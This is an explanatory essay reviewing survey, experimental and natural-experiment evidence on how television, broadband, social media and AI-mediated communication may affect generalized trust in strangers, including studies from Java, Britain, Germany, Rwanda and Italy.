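# Could AI-mediated communication erode generalized trust? Lessons from television, social media and online platforms

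## What generalized trust is and how a communication technology could change it

Generalized trust, also called social trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Economists and sociologists treat it as one part of social capital, the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. It matters because no contract covers most everyday dealings, such as buying a used bicycle or following a stranger's directions. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) recounts a 1997 estimate by Knack and Keefer that a country one standard deviation higher in trust could expect economic growth more than half a standard deviation faster. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of trusting Americans say they would bring in a neighbour's mail or water their plants, compared with 67% of distrusting Americans,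 but cautions that cause and effect are hard to separate.

People learn about strangers partly by meeting them and partly through media. The political scientist Robert Putnam partly blamed television for the decline of American social capital, and later writers made similar claims about the internet and social media. The worry now extends to AI systems that write or edit the messages people send one another.

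Generalized trust differs from particularized trust, which is trust in people one knows or shares a group with, and from institutional trust, which is confidence in bodies such as governments, courts and news organisations. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026), a series of national US surveys, shows that levels of the three can differ widely. In June 2026, 92% of adults said they trust their immediate family a great deal or a fair amount, and 72% said the same of someone they recognise from the neighbourhood. 34% said so of a stranger who strikes up a conversation, 6% of an unknown caller with something to sell, and 26% of members of Congress and other federal elected officials.

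Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness, which is how people behave when others rely on them. A student who leaves a laptop with a stranger in a café shows trust, and the stranger who keeps an eye on it shows trustworthiness. A technology can change either one. If it makes strangers more dishonest, people are right to trust them less. If strangers behave as well as before but people stop trusting them anyway, both sides miss out on dealings that would have gone well.

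### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure generalized trust with a single survey question. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked American adults whether most people can be trusted or whether one "can't be too careful" with them. The question is easy to ask and has a long history, but respondents have to decide for themselves who "most people" are and what they would be trusting them with.

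The trust game measures trust through decisions about money instead of stated opinions. One player receives a sum and may send any part of it to another player. The experimenters multiply the transfer, and the recipient decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

Glaeser and colleagues compared the two measures. They gave Harvard undergraduates a long questionnaire and, three to four weeks later, had 196 of them play a game in pairs. The partners met briefly and were then separated. Each sender had $15 and could pass some of it to the recipient. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of the money. Students who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an index of three trust questions did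 predict how much money recipients gave back, with a correlation of 0.34. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others partly by themselves, so honest people say that others are honest.

More specific questions predicted the amount sent better than the general trust question did. Students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. An index of past behaviour (lending money, lending possessions, leaving the door unlocked) also predicted the amount sent, with a correlation of 0.22. In a companion experiment, the students put a price on an envelope that was addressed to them, held $10 and would be dropped in a public place for a passer-by to find. The general trust question again predicted little, and the questions about strangers predicted more.

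The failure of the general question calls for some caution, because 71 percent of senders handed over the full $15, which left little variation to explain. The standard error on the 22 cents was about a dollar, so a true gap of two dollars would still fit the data. The players were also students in one economics course. Even so, the result makes trust surveys harder to interpret, because a national fall in trusting answers might reflect a fall in respondents' own honesty rather than a loss of faith in others. *On the economics and biology of trust* also presents evidence that dislike of risk and dislike of betrayal help to predict survey answers, so those answers measure more than beliefs about other people.

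Small changes in question wording greatly affect the results. Silver and colleagues put the trusting share of Americans at 34% in 2023–24, from a survey of 36,908 adults. The Marquette polls, with 4,500 respondents in 2026, put it at 54%. The surveys offered different alternatives to "most people can be trusted", so the higher figure is not good evidence that trust recovered. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for the 2025 essay shows how results differ when one organisation tries several alternatives.

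| Survey | Alternative to trusting most people | Share trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues, 2023–24 | You can't be too careful | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2025 | Most people can't be trusted | 55% |
| Marquette Law School Poll, 2026 | Most people can't be trusted | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | Trust "not too much" or "not at all" | About 60% |

When Pew and Marquette offer the same alternative answer, their results are within a point of each other, so wording probably accounts for most of the 20-point gap, though the samples and dates also differ. A person can believe that most people are honest and still lock the door, and the older wording pushes that person towards the distrustful answer. People's answers are also not entirely consistent. In Marquette's June poll, 59% of adults said most people would take advantage of them given the chance, although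 a majority in that year's polls also said most people can be trusted.

The question is still useful. Pew finds that the same groups, including younger people and those with lower incomes, are less trusting under both main wordings. Some differences between countries are also too large for phrasing to explain. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which used one wording throughout, records 83% of people as trusting in Sweden and 14% in Turkey. Comparisons over time need the same wording and preferably the same interview method.

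### When it makes sense to trust

A simple rule connects beliefs to behaviour. Let G be the gain if the other person honours one's trust, L the loss if that person betrays it, and p the believed chance of honesty. Trusting brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, and this is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (G + L).

If a buyer would gain $10 from a purchase when the seller is honest and lose $15 when the seller is not, the threshold is 15/25, or 0.6. The buyer goes ahead if they think seven in ten sellers are honest, but not if they think only five in ten are. If being cheated also upsets the buyer as much as losing another $5, L becomes 20 and the threshold rises to about 0.67. Two people with identical beliefs about strangers can therefore act differently, which is one reason to expect survey answers and game behaviour to diverge.

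Under this rule, a small drop in p from 0.62 to 0.58 stops the purchase, but a larger drop from 0.95 to 0.80 does not. The rule describes people only approximately. Senders in the Harvard game sent $12.41 on average and got back $12.30, so trusting roughly broke even, yet most of them sent everything they had.

A medium can change p, or the stakes, in several ways. One is displacement, in which time with a screen replaces time with other people. If p comes partly from experience, displacement leaves people with less evidence to base it on. The envelope experiment gives this some support. Students who said an anonymous stranger had once been generous to them valued the envelope 88 cents higher, and those who had recently lost something in the mail valued it less. A distrustful person who avoids strangers also gets few chances to find out that the distrust was excessive.

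A medium can also change how people picture others they never meet. *Media and Social Capital* (Campante, Durante and Tesei, 2021) reviews a model in which people join a collective project when p ≥ C/(θ + C), where θ is the benefit of success and C is the cost of failure. This is the same rule as before with different letters. People in the model don't know how many others are willing to join, so they infer it from their own willingness and from the people they observe. Suppose a willing person starts with even odds that 70% of the public is willing rather than 30%. Their own willingness raises their estimate of the chance that the public is mostly willing to 0.7. Seeing one more willing person raises it to about 0.84, while seeing an unwilling person instead returns it to 0.5. If the threshold is 0.6, seeing that one unwilling person is enough to stop them from joining. Programmes or feeds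 that over-represent selfish people could have the same effect on viewers who assume the sample is representative.

A communication technology could also change trust through the messages themselves. Readers look for costly signals, acts that reveal a quality because they are harder for people who lack it, such as a carefully written letter from an applicant who has studied the job. If a tool makes such a letter equally easy for everyone to write, the letter no longer helps the reader tell applicants apart, even if all of them are honest. Separately, if a tool makes fraud easier to attempt, a larger share of the people who make contact may be fraudsters, in which case a lower p is accurate.

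Guarantees reduce how much the buyer can lose. If a marketplace refunds $10 of the buyer's $15 loss, L falls to 5 and the threshold to one third, so even someone who thinks most sellers are dishonest may still buy. Such a buyer has assurance, which is confidence based on the refund rather than on the seller's character.

In each of these cases, p can be the chance that a particular seller or email is honest, or the chance that people in general are. Only the belief about people in general is generalized trust. Someone may come to doubt every unexpected email without thinking any worse of people in general, so whether doubt about messages spreads to people is an empirical question.

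### AI-mediated communication

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) named the subject in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They define it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative goal. Systems differ in how much they help and how closely the user supervises them. Gmail offers a few short replies and the user picks one. Other systems draft the whole message for the sender to approve, which Hancock and colleagues still described as a future development. With an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, the person may set a goal and leave the writing and negotiating to the software. Receivers can also use AI, for instance to judge whether a sender is lying.

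The definition excludes voice assistants such as Siri, which talk with their users but do not represent anyone else. Hancock and colleagues also leave out news feeds and spam filters, which affect what passes between people, because including every such algorithm would make the category too broad to study. *From Content to Strategy (2026)* uses the term "AI-guided communication" for a newer, borderline practice in which the user asks a chatbot what to say, or how to handle a quarrel, and then writes the message alone. The chatbot may have considerable influence on the message, even though the wording is the sender's own.

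AI-written text is now common in public. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that by late 2024, language models had helped produce about 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and used AI-detection software, correcting for its errors, to estimate how many contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimated share was 24% in August 2026 and had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least connected ones, which include small-business and personal pages.

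Other counts differ because they measure different things. Pew Research Center ran 490,000 English-language pages through one detector for *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). It found signs of AI in about 10% of pages sampled in July 2026 and in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026). Older pages pull the overall figure down, so the 35% figure better reflects what people are writing now.

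LinkedIn, where people post under their own names, comes closer to communication between individuals. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts there. In their own analysis of 995,629 posts, people who increased their use of AI received 5.6% more reactions and comments per post in the later half of their posting history, while those who cut back received 6.4% fewer.

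None of these figures covers private email or text messages, where a change in trust between people might matter most. The method would work poorly on them even if researchers had access, since Wu and colleagues had to drop every post under 50 words as too short to score. Surveys give only a rough idea of the potential reach. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, but a lot of that use is searching for information.

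### Why correlations mislead

Comparing heavy and light users of a medium cannot by itself show whether the medium changes trust, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In Marquette Law School polls, 59% of Americans who used at most one social media platform in the past week say most people can be trusted, against 46% of those who used five or more. But heavy users are mostly younger, and only 35% of Americans born in the 2000s are trusting, compared with 77% of those born before 1960. Within each birth cohort, there is no consistent relationship between the number of platforms used and trust. Among the youngest, 34% of both the lightest and the heaviest users are trusting. Causation may also run the other way, if wary people prefer to stay home with a screen. Comparisons between countries have similar problems and can even show the opposite correlation. Using surveys from 36 mostly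 wealthy countries, Campante and colleagues find that wider internet access is associated with higher trust in the years since Facebook arrived, but they warn against reading any of their correlations as causal.

A natural experiment gets around this by comparing people who got a medium with people who didn't, when the difference in access had nothing to do with how trusting they were. In Indonesia, mountains blocked television signals to some villages and not to others. In Germany, a mistake by the state telephone company in the 1990s delayed broadband for part of the population. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the medium caused any later difference in trust. But the groups may differ in other ways, since a mountain can isolate a village from roads and markets as well as from television. Researchers therefore compare places with similar terrain and check whether they differed before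 the signal came.

The accident also changes access to television, and not everyone with access watches. Suppose a good signal raises the share of villagers who watch television by 50 percentage points and lowers the share who trust others by 2 points. If the signal affects trust only through watching, then among the people it turned into viewers, watching lowered the share who trust others by 2 divided by 0.5, or 4 points. This estimate applies to those people in that period, with the programmes then on air. We cannot tell from it whether they trusted less because they met fewer neighbours or because of what they saw on the screen.

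AI writing tools offer fewer accidents of this kind, since anyone with an internet connection could start using them at about the same time. Researchers have relied more on randomised trials, which assign by chance who gets an AI-written message or who is told that a message is AI-written. Random assignment keeps age, temperament and all other differences between users and non-users from biasing the results, but a trial that ends after one exchange cannot show how years of such exchanges change a person's view of strangers.

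## Time spent with media instead of with people

Robert Putnam's case against television was mainly about how people spend their evenings. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), he documented a decline in American civic engagement and trust that began in the 1960s and sped up in the 1990s. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) recounts his suggestion that television, video players and computer games had taken over hours that people used to spend with one another. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) notes that Putnam acknowledged having little causal evidence and relied on a single study, which followed the arrival of television in three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s.

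The argument is that free time is limited, so an extra hour of television has to replace something else. If it replaces a savings club or a neighbourhood committee, the viewer sees the other members less often. Regular meetings discourage cheating, because someone who fails to repay a loan will face the lender again next week, and the other members will hear about it. When people meet less often, this pressure weakens, and they may have good reason to trust one another less.

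A club member who sees the others pay their share at each weekly meeting also learns that they are reliable, and may come to think better of people in general. This last step is the least certain, because a person can trust fellow members without changing their mind about anyone outside the club.

Watching television instead of dealing with people could keep a wary person from learning how honest others are. Suppose 90% of people are honest, but someone starts with a guess of 50%, held as firmly as if they had dealt with four people and been cheated by two. After twenty more dealings, eighteen of them honest, their estimate rises to 20 out of 24, or 83%. If television halves the number of dealings to ten, nine of them honest, the estimate rises only to 11 out of 14, or 79%. If a purchase makes sense only when at least 80% of sellers are honest, they would buy after twenty dealings but not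 after ten. The effect reverses for someone who starts out believing that nearly everyone is honest, because dealing with people would lower their trust and television would slow that decline.

### Mountains and television in Java

Olken surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Villagers there took part in many group activities that television could displace. The average village had 179 groups, or one for every 15 adults, including religious study circles, neighbourhood associations and savings clubs. The average adult went to about 11 meetings in three months. Villagers also spent about two hours a day watching television and another hour listening to the radio.

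Broadcasters placed their transmitters to reach the big cities, so a village's reception depended heavily on whether a mountain stood in the way. Olken compared villages within the same district, an area roughly 33 kilometres across, and controlled for elevation and distance to towns. After dropping two subdistricts with extreme reception, he found no clear relationship between reception and 24 village characteristics, many of them recorded in 1990, before private television arrived.

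With each additional channel, people spent 14 more minutes a day on broadcasts, split evenly between television and radio. Better reception did not lead more households to buy a television, so the increase came from people watching more. Villages had about 7% fewer groups for each additional channel, and attendance at meetings was 11% lower. The number of groups that ran a savings club fell by 14%, while religious groups showed no significant change. People did not make up for the lost meetings by visiting each other at home, and visits seemed to fall too, especially those involving households without a television.

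Olken also asked whether villagers trusted various people or thought they had to be careful with them.

| Whom the question was about | Average share trusting | Change per additional channel, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 25% | −3.6 |
| People in the same village | 52% | −5.3 |
| People in the same neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 (not statistically significant) |
| The village head | 71% | −4.0 |
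| The village parliament | 69% | −5.3 |
| The government | 55% | −3.6 |
| The president | 53% | −3.3 |

He puts the effect at about 4 points, or 16% of the average level. For people in general, the range allowing for statistical error is about 1.6 to 5.6 points.

Displacement explains part of this pattern well. Villagers who skip meetings lose touch with people from the other end of the village, but they still pass their neighbours every day, and trust in neighbours hardly changed. Displacement is less able to explain why trust in the president fell, since few villagers would have judged him from personal contact. Olken concludes that broadcasts changed people's attitudes as well as how they spent their time, so what they saw and heard may also have mattered.

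The fall in trust did no measurable harm to village government. Every village in the survey was building a road with public money, under a programme that required open meetings about the spending. Olken's team attended the meetings, and engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. Attendance was about 3% lower for each additional channel, but about as many people spoke, and they were about as likely to bring up corruption. On average, villages could not account for roughly a quarter of the money, but the missing share was no larger where reception was better, and on some measures it was smaller. Formal checks on the project may have partly made up for the lower trust and participation.

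There are two main reasons for caution. Villages with good television reception tend to have good radio reception as well, so Olken could not tell which of the two lowered trust. The trust result also comes from a single survey, conducted at one time. Olken ran a second test using the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993. Each channel that a subdistrict gained reduced the share of people taking part in any social group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. But the data for this test cover participation, not trust.

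The second test also relied on village heads' reports of which channels their villages could receive. When Olken used those same reports in the Java analysis, he found no significant link between reception and either viewing time or the number of groups. He suspects the question was too loose because it did not ask whether the picture was clear enough to watch. His explanation is plausible, but it means the second test gives weaker support to the first.

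### Commercial television, broadband and Facebook

Researchers have made similar comparisons in richer countries. Campante and colleagues review a 2019 study by Durante, Pinotti and Tesei of Mediaset, a commercial television network that showed only light entertainment as it spread across Italy in the 1980s. Signal strength varied between neighbouring municipalities, and people who grew up with a good signal were less likely to take part in voluntary associations as adults. People may pick up the habit of joining groups when young, in which case a few years of television replacing time with others could have effects that last for decades.

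Geraci and colleagues used telephone wiring in Britain much as the Java study used mountains. Broadband ran over copper lines and slowed sharply with distance from the local exchange. The network dated from the 1930s, when distance made no difference to call quality. Using surveys that followed the same people for years, they compared how those living near an exchange and those living far from one changed after broadband took off in 2005. Living 1.8 kilometres closer reduced a person's likelihood of taking part in a civic or political organisation by 4.7% in relative terms, or about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 28%. The relative fall was about 10% for voluntary service groups and 19% for political parties. People met their friends and chatted with their neighbours about as often as before.

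Trust did not fall measurably either. Geraci and colleagues had data on trust only for the early broadband years, from 2005 to 2008. People nearer the exchange were slightly more trusting, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Geraci and colleagues suggest that trust is a persistent trait, mostly inherited from earlier generations, and less sensitive than club membership to how people spend their time.

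Their data give that conclusion only limited support. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange raised the share of people reporting broadband at home by only about one percentage point. Even if broadband had greatly changed those few people's trust, the average would hardly have moved. The small rise in access also makes the participation result harder to interpret, because participation fell by slightly more than access rose. Unless the reports of access were wrong, distance must have affected participation largely through the speed of existing connections. Geraci and colleagues consider those reports unreliable, since many customers did not know how fast their connection was.

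*Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) found no sign that home broadband harmed social life in Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company wired parts of East Germany with an advanced type of fibre that later turned out to be incompatible with standard broadband. It served about 11% of East German households. In 2008, people who had been living in these areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband at home. They had also become slightly less active than others on an index combining cultural outings, socialising, volunteering and political involvement. Before broadband arrived, the two groups had not differed significantly.

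Scaled up to the people whose access depended on the wiring, the result implies that broadband raised the index by 1.3 standard deviations. That would lift an average person above about 90% of the population, which is too large an effect to take literally. The estimate is also very imprecise, so it can only suggest that a large negative effect is unlikely. A simpler comparison that followed individuals as they gained broadband showed a much smaller gain. Trust was not one of the outcomes studied.

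*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problems of geography by using a randomised trial. A group of American Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. They spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone, so Facebook had been displacing some of both. The extra socialising was with people they already knew, so the result has more to do with particularized trust than with trust in strangers.

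### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what people did with each medium. Campante and colleagues argue that entertainment tends to crowd out social and political activity, while relevant information tends to encourage it. They cite American voter turnout, which rose with radio in the 1920s and 1930s but fell when television arrived. The internet offers both kinds of content, so people can use it to play a game at home or to find out about a concert and buy a ticket.

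Geraci and colleagues use this idea to explain the gap between their results and the German ones. In 2005, British internet users were more likely than Germans to shop, play games and look for other entertainment online. Germans were more likely to use the internet to learn, keep in touch with others and follow public affairs, and were already more active in civic life. The explanation is reasonable, but Geraci and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and a comparison of two countries can't test it. The surveys also cover all of Germany, while the wiring mistake affected only the east.

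British broadband seems to have reduced contact mainly in places where people meet others from outside their own circle, such as volunteer groups. These groups need members to turn up at a set time, so they compete directly with an evening online. Chats with neighbours take no planning, since they mostly happen on the way in or out of the house. People are strongly motivated to see their friends, and the internet also makes friendships easier to keep up. If trust in strangers grows out of meeting people from outside one's circle, the loss matters more than the small overall change in social life suggests.

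Groups can also collapse if too many members leave. A savings club with twelve members may survive the loss of two but fold after the loss of five, which leaves even the members who never watched television without a club. A television signal reaches a whole village at once, so it can draw away enough members to make many of its groups fold. The Facebook trial could not have detected this effect, because it removed scattered individuals from the site while most of their friends stayed on it.

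### Why the Javanese figure does not scale up

Olken's result gives implausible figures when extrapolated as a constant rate per minute. A drop of four points in trust for 14 extra minutes of broadcasting would mean a drop of 17 points for an hour. Only 25% of villagers trusted people in general, so about an hour and a half of extra broadcasting would leave nobody trusting at all. The same rate implies that the three hours villagers already spent on television and radio had lowered trust by 51 points, and that about three quarters of them would have been trusting without any broadcasts.

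The rate is unreliable partly because it comes from small differences around an average of three hours a day. The fifteenth extra minute of viewing may replace time at a village meeting, while the hundredth may replace sleep or housework. An additional channel also brings new programmes and keeps neighbours at home, but dividing the whole effect by a villager's own minutes attributes all of it to that villager's own viewing. Olken gives a similar warning about his participation figures, since new programmes or lower trust could also have kept people away from groups.

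The estimate therefore measures the effect of one more television channel in rural Java around 2003. It is a reason to expect that displacement can lower trust, but it can't predict the effect of an hour with another medium, especially a chatbot, which differs from Javanese television more than most media do.

### Chatbots as company

Television can take up an evening that someone might have spent talking to a friend. A chatbot can do the same, and it can also take the friend's place in the conversation. Whether chatbot use reduces human contact depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone who chats with an AI system instead of watching television alone does not spend less time with people.

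*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the person liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

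People who used the chatbot more each day socialised less with others and were lonelier. This is the closest finding to evidence that chatbots displace time with people, but the researchers did not control how much people used the chatbot, and people with little company may turn to one more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare them with people who didn't.

The measures were also not designed to detect a change in generalized trust. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the main outcomes as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers measured socialising with a short standard scale that asks about relatives and friends, so a person could stop dealing with strangers entirely and get the same score.

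*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, and monitored them for three weeks to make sure they did so every day. This design can show whether a companion chatbot affects people's relationships more than another screen pastime does. It is less suited to measuring whether chatbot use displaces time with other people, because word games take up time too. If both groups saw their friends less often by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect. A fuller test would add a third group whose members spend the time as they please.

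Three or four weeks may also be too short. In the Italian study, the effects of television showed up in adults who had watched it when they were young. People form their view of strangers over years, so a month with fewer encounters would change it little even if the displacement theory were correct.

### Small requests to strangers

Machines can also replace brief exchanges with strangers. A person lost in an unfamiliar city once had to ask someone the way, and now looks at a map on a phone. Kushlev and Proulx (2016), in *The Social Costs of Ubiquitous Information*, argue that this convenience may erode trust, because people who no longer need strangers' help have fewer casual conversations with them. This argument needs fewer steps than Putnam's, because help from a passer-by is direct evidence about strangers, whereas a good experience in a savings club is evidence about its members.

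Kushlev and Proulx looked for such a link in a survey of about 2,200 Americans. People who more often got information from their phones had less trust in people they were meeting for the first time, in their neighbours, and in people of other religions and nationalities, but not in their families. People who got more of their information from other sources, such as newspapers, television news and the internet in general, were slightly more trusting of all these groups. Kushlev and Proulx take this as a sign that what matters is having information at hand while out, since someone who is lost can't use a desktop computer to find their way.

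Phone use is only weakly linked to trust in strangers, accounting for about half of one percent of the variation. Kushlev and Proulx argue that a tiny effect can still matter when it applies to millions of people, which is true if the effect is causal.

After adjustment for age, income, education and the use of other sources, phone use was also associated with lower trust in people whom respondents knew personally. That link was almost as strong as the one for strangers, and slightly stronger than the one for neighbours. Asking fewer passers-by for directions should not make anyone trust their friends less, so some other difference between heavy and light phone users may explain the lower trust.

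Wariness of others could also lead people to use their phones more. Kushlev and Proulx tried to rule this out by adjusting for how much people relied on others for information, and the link between phone use and wariness remained. But that survey question was about friends and colleagues, so it can't identify people who avoid asking strangers. They accept that only an experiment could establish the direction of causation.

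If the argument is right, AI could extend the effect to many more kinds of request. A map app replaces asking someone for directions. A chatbot can also explain how to fix a dripping tap, what a letter from the tax office means or which bus pass to buy, which a person might once have asked a neighbour, a clerk or someone in the queue. Many people use chatbots to look things up, so the number of such questions could be large.

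How much contact this removes again depends on what people would have done otherwise. They would have put many of these questions to a search engine, which had already replaced asking a neighbour, and others to a relative. The effect on trust also depends on whether strangers would usually have given them a friendly answer or brushed them off, because people who lose these encounters lose evidence of how kind strangers are.

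## How media portray other people

Most people meet only a tiny fraction of their compatriots, so they judge the rest partly by the people they see on screens and read about. Producers, editors and ranking algorithms select those people for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Crime dramas have to include criminals, and editors have no reason to report that someone walked home safely. Media could therefore lower trust even if they didn't keep people at home. This might explain why better television reception in Java lowered trust even in the president.

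### Inferring from a biased sample

The model Campante and colleagues use to organise their review helps show how much a biased sample matters. In the earlier example, society is either in a cooperative state, where 70% of people are willing to cooperate, or in an uncooperative one, where 30% are. A cooperative person who starts with even odds treats their own attitude as evidence and gives the cooperative state a probability of 0.70. After seeing another cooperator, they raise it to 0.84.

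More generally, let π be the probability that a person gives the cooperative state before considering any evidence. Let z be the share of cooperators in that state, and 1 − z their share in the other. If the person has counted n more cooperators than uncooperative people, themselves included, their estimate is

πzⁿ / [πzⁿ + (1 − π)(1 − z)ⁿ].

Only the difference between the numbers of cooperative and uncooperative people observed matters. In a cooperative society, ten people chosen at random would typically include seven cooperators, and a cooperative person who saw them would become 99% sure of living in a cooperative society. If the ten are instead television characters, and only four are cooperative, the viewer's estimate falls to 30%. After twenty characters in the same proportions, it falls to 7%, so watching more television makes the viewer more confident in the wrong answer.

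A viewer who understood the casting would not make this mistake. If seven in ten people are cooperative but only four in ten characters are, the programme must be picking uncooperative people three and a half times as readily. In an uncooperative society, the same casting would make only about one character in ten cooperative. Someone who knew this would treat four in ten as evidence of a cooperative society and give that state a probability of 0.98. The damage therefore comes from misjudging how the programme chose its characters, an error people seem prone to. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023) cites research showing that people tend to treat a small sample as representative, and that the bias is stronger when they are judging something undesirable.

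The sample can also make people look better than they are. On social networks, people mostly see others who resemble them, which researchers call homophily. Suppose that half the times a cooperator would have encountered an uncooperative person, the network shows them another cooperator instead. Seeing one more cooperator is then weaker evidence and should raise the estimate from 0.70 to only 0.75. People who don't notice the sorting will still raise it to 0.84.

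Because media reach many people at once, they can also change the behaviour of people who have seen nothing discouraging themselves. In the model, a cooperator who has met only other cooperators may still stay out of a joint project, because they know that others have seen less cooperation and are likely to stay out too.

### The mean world debate

The best-known claim that media portrayals make people less trusting comes from the communication researcher George Gerbner. In the 1970s and 1980s, he and his colleagues argued that television shows far more violence than most viewers encounter, and that heavy viewers come to see the world as a mean place where they can't be too careful with other people. In surveys, heavy viewers did tend to give more distrustful answers.

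The political scientist Eric Uslaner replied in 1998 that the link between television and trust disappears after adjusting for other differences between people, above all how optimistic they are. People who expect their lives to get worse may both trust less and watch more television. But in a later national survey of 1,800 people aged 14 to 22, which measured pessimism directly, those who watched more television were still less trusting after adjusting for their outlook.

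Such surveys are a poor test of Gerbner's claim, because most only counted hours of viewing. If he is right, an hour of murder mysteries should make the world look meaner than an hour of gardening programmes, but both add the same amount to the total. We would also expect a link between hours and distrust if television affected trust only by keeping people at home. A better test would compare people who watch or hear different things, not just different amounts.

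### Reconciliation radio in Rwanda

Rwanda comes closer to such a test. In 1994, Hutu extremists killed more than 70% of the country's Tutsi minority. Campante and colleagues review evidence that a hate radio station increased the violence, especially attacks by groups. The government that took power afterwards used its own station, Radio Rwanda, to promote reconciliation and a shared national identity.

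Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity*, compared villages that could receive Radio Rwanda with villages where hills blocked the signal. They gave 438 people in 52 villages a series of tasks, including a trust game. People within range of the station offered 47% more to partners from the other ethnic group. They were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group to work with face to face on a task. Reception of other stations did not produce these differences, so time spent listening to the radio is unlikely to explain them.

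The goodwill among villagers within the station's range seems to have been real, even though they had reason to fake it. Rwanda's government punishes people it suspects of ethnic prejudice and has informants in the villages. Blouin and Mukand had some people make their trust-game offers in private and others in public. Within range, public and private offers were about the same. Outside it, public offers were over 25% higher, which suggests that people there were more generous when others could see.

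The broadcasts did not change how much people trusted members of their own ethnic group, and Blouin and Mukand conclude that the broadcasts improved relations between the groups without raising trust in general. Portraying one group more favourably may therefore do little for generalized trust, except where distrust of that group was a large part of people's distrust of strangers. Rwanda is also unusual because the government controls the media, so listeners would have heard little that contradicted its message.

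### Social media and the people who post most

Professionals decide which people appear on television, while social media users become visible by posting. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a recurring finding that a tiny, very active minority produces most political content while most users only read it. Readers learn little about the users who don't post.

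*E-participation* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2014) examined trust and online networking using Italian household surveys from 2010 and 2011. People who used social networking sites, chats or forums met their friends more often but trusted strangers less. To separate cause from effect, Sabatini and Sarracino used the fact that fast internet reached some regions earlier than others because of Italy's terrain, and they found the same pattern.

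Displacement does not easily explain why trust would fall among people who see more of their friends, although they may have seen fewer strangers. Sabatini and Sarracino suspect hate speech, but the surveys did not record what people read online. The regional comparison also can't isolate the effect of social networking, because fast internet brings news, games and shopping as well as Facebook, and any of them could have affected trust.

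*Civility and Trust in Social Media* (Antoci, Bonelli and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of hostile comments on trust in a laboratory experiment with 412 students in Bologna. One group read four real Facebook threads full of abuse. In one thread, commenters attacked Roma children at a school, and in another they were delighted that a teenager had been hurt climbing a fence near the Colosseum. A second group read the same threads with polite comments that the experimenters had written. A third read short news items on the same subjects, without comments. Everyone then played a trust game with an anonymous partner, in which senders could pass on up to 10 units of money and the experimenters tripled the amount sent.

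Senders who had read news items sent about 4 units. Those who had read polite threads sent 1.4 units more, a statistically significant difference. Those who had read abusive threads sent 0.8 units more, but that difference was not significant. The journal version, *Civility and trust in social media* (2019), draws the same conclusion. Some later papers nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that online abuse erodes trust. Allowing for statistical error, the abusive threads could have lowered the amount sent by about 0.4 units at most, so they probably caused no large immediate loss of trust.

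The benefit of politeness is also less certain than Antoci and colleagues suggest. They state that polite threads raised trust compared with both abusive threads and news items, but the estimates for the two kinds of thread differ by only 0.6 units, about the size of the standard error on each. Some of the increase may have come from reading any conversation, polite or not.

Antoci and colleagues think the abuse had no effect because participants were used to it. This fits the signal model, in which people learn nothing from seeing exactly what they expected. But if this explanation is right, the experiment can't show whether earlier abuse had lowered participants' trust, because they were all experienced Facebook users.

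People may also overestimate how many users post the abuse. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,090 American adults in three studies. On average, participants guessed that more than 40% of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment. The actual figure was about 3% over 18 months. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had.

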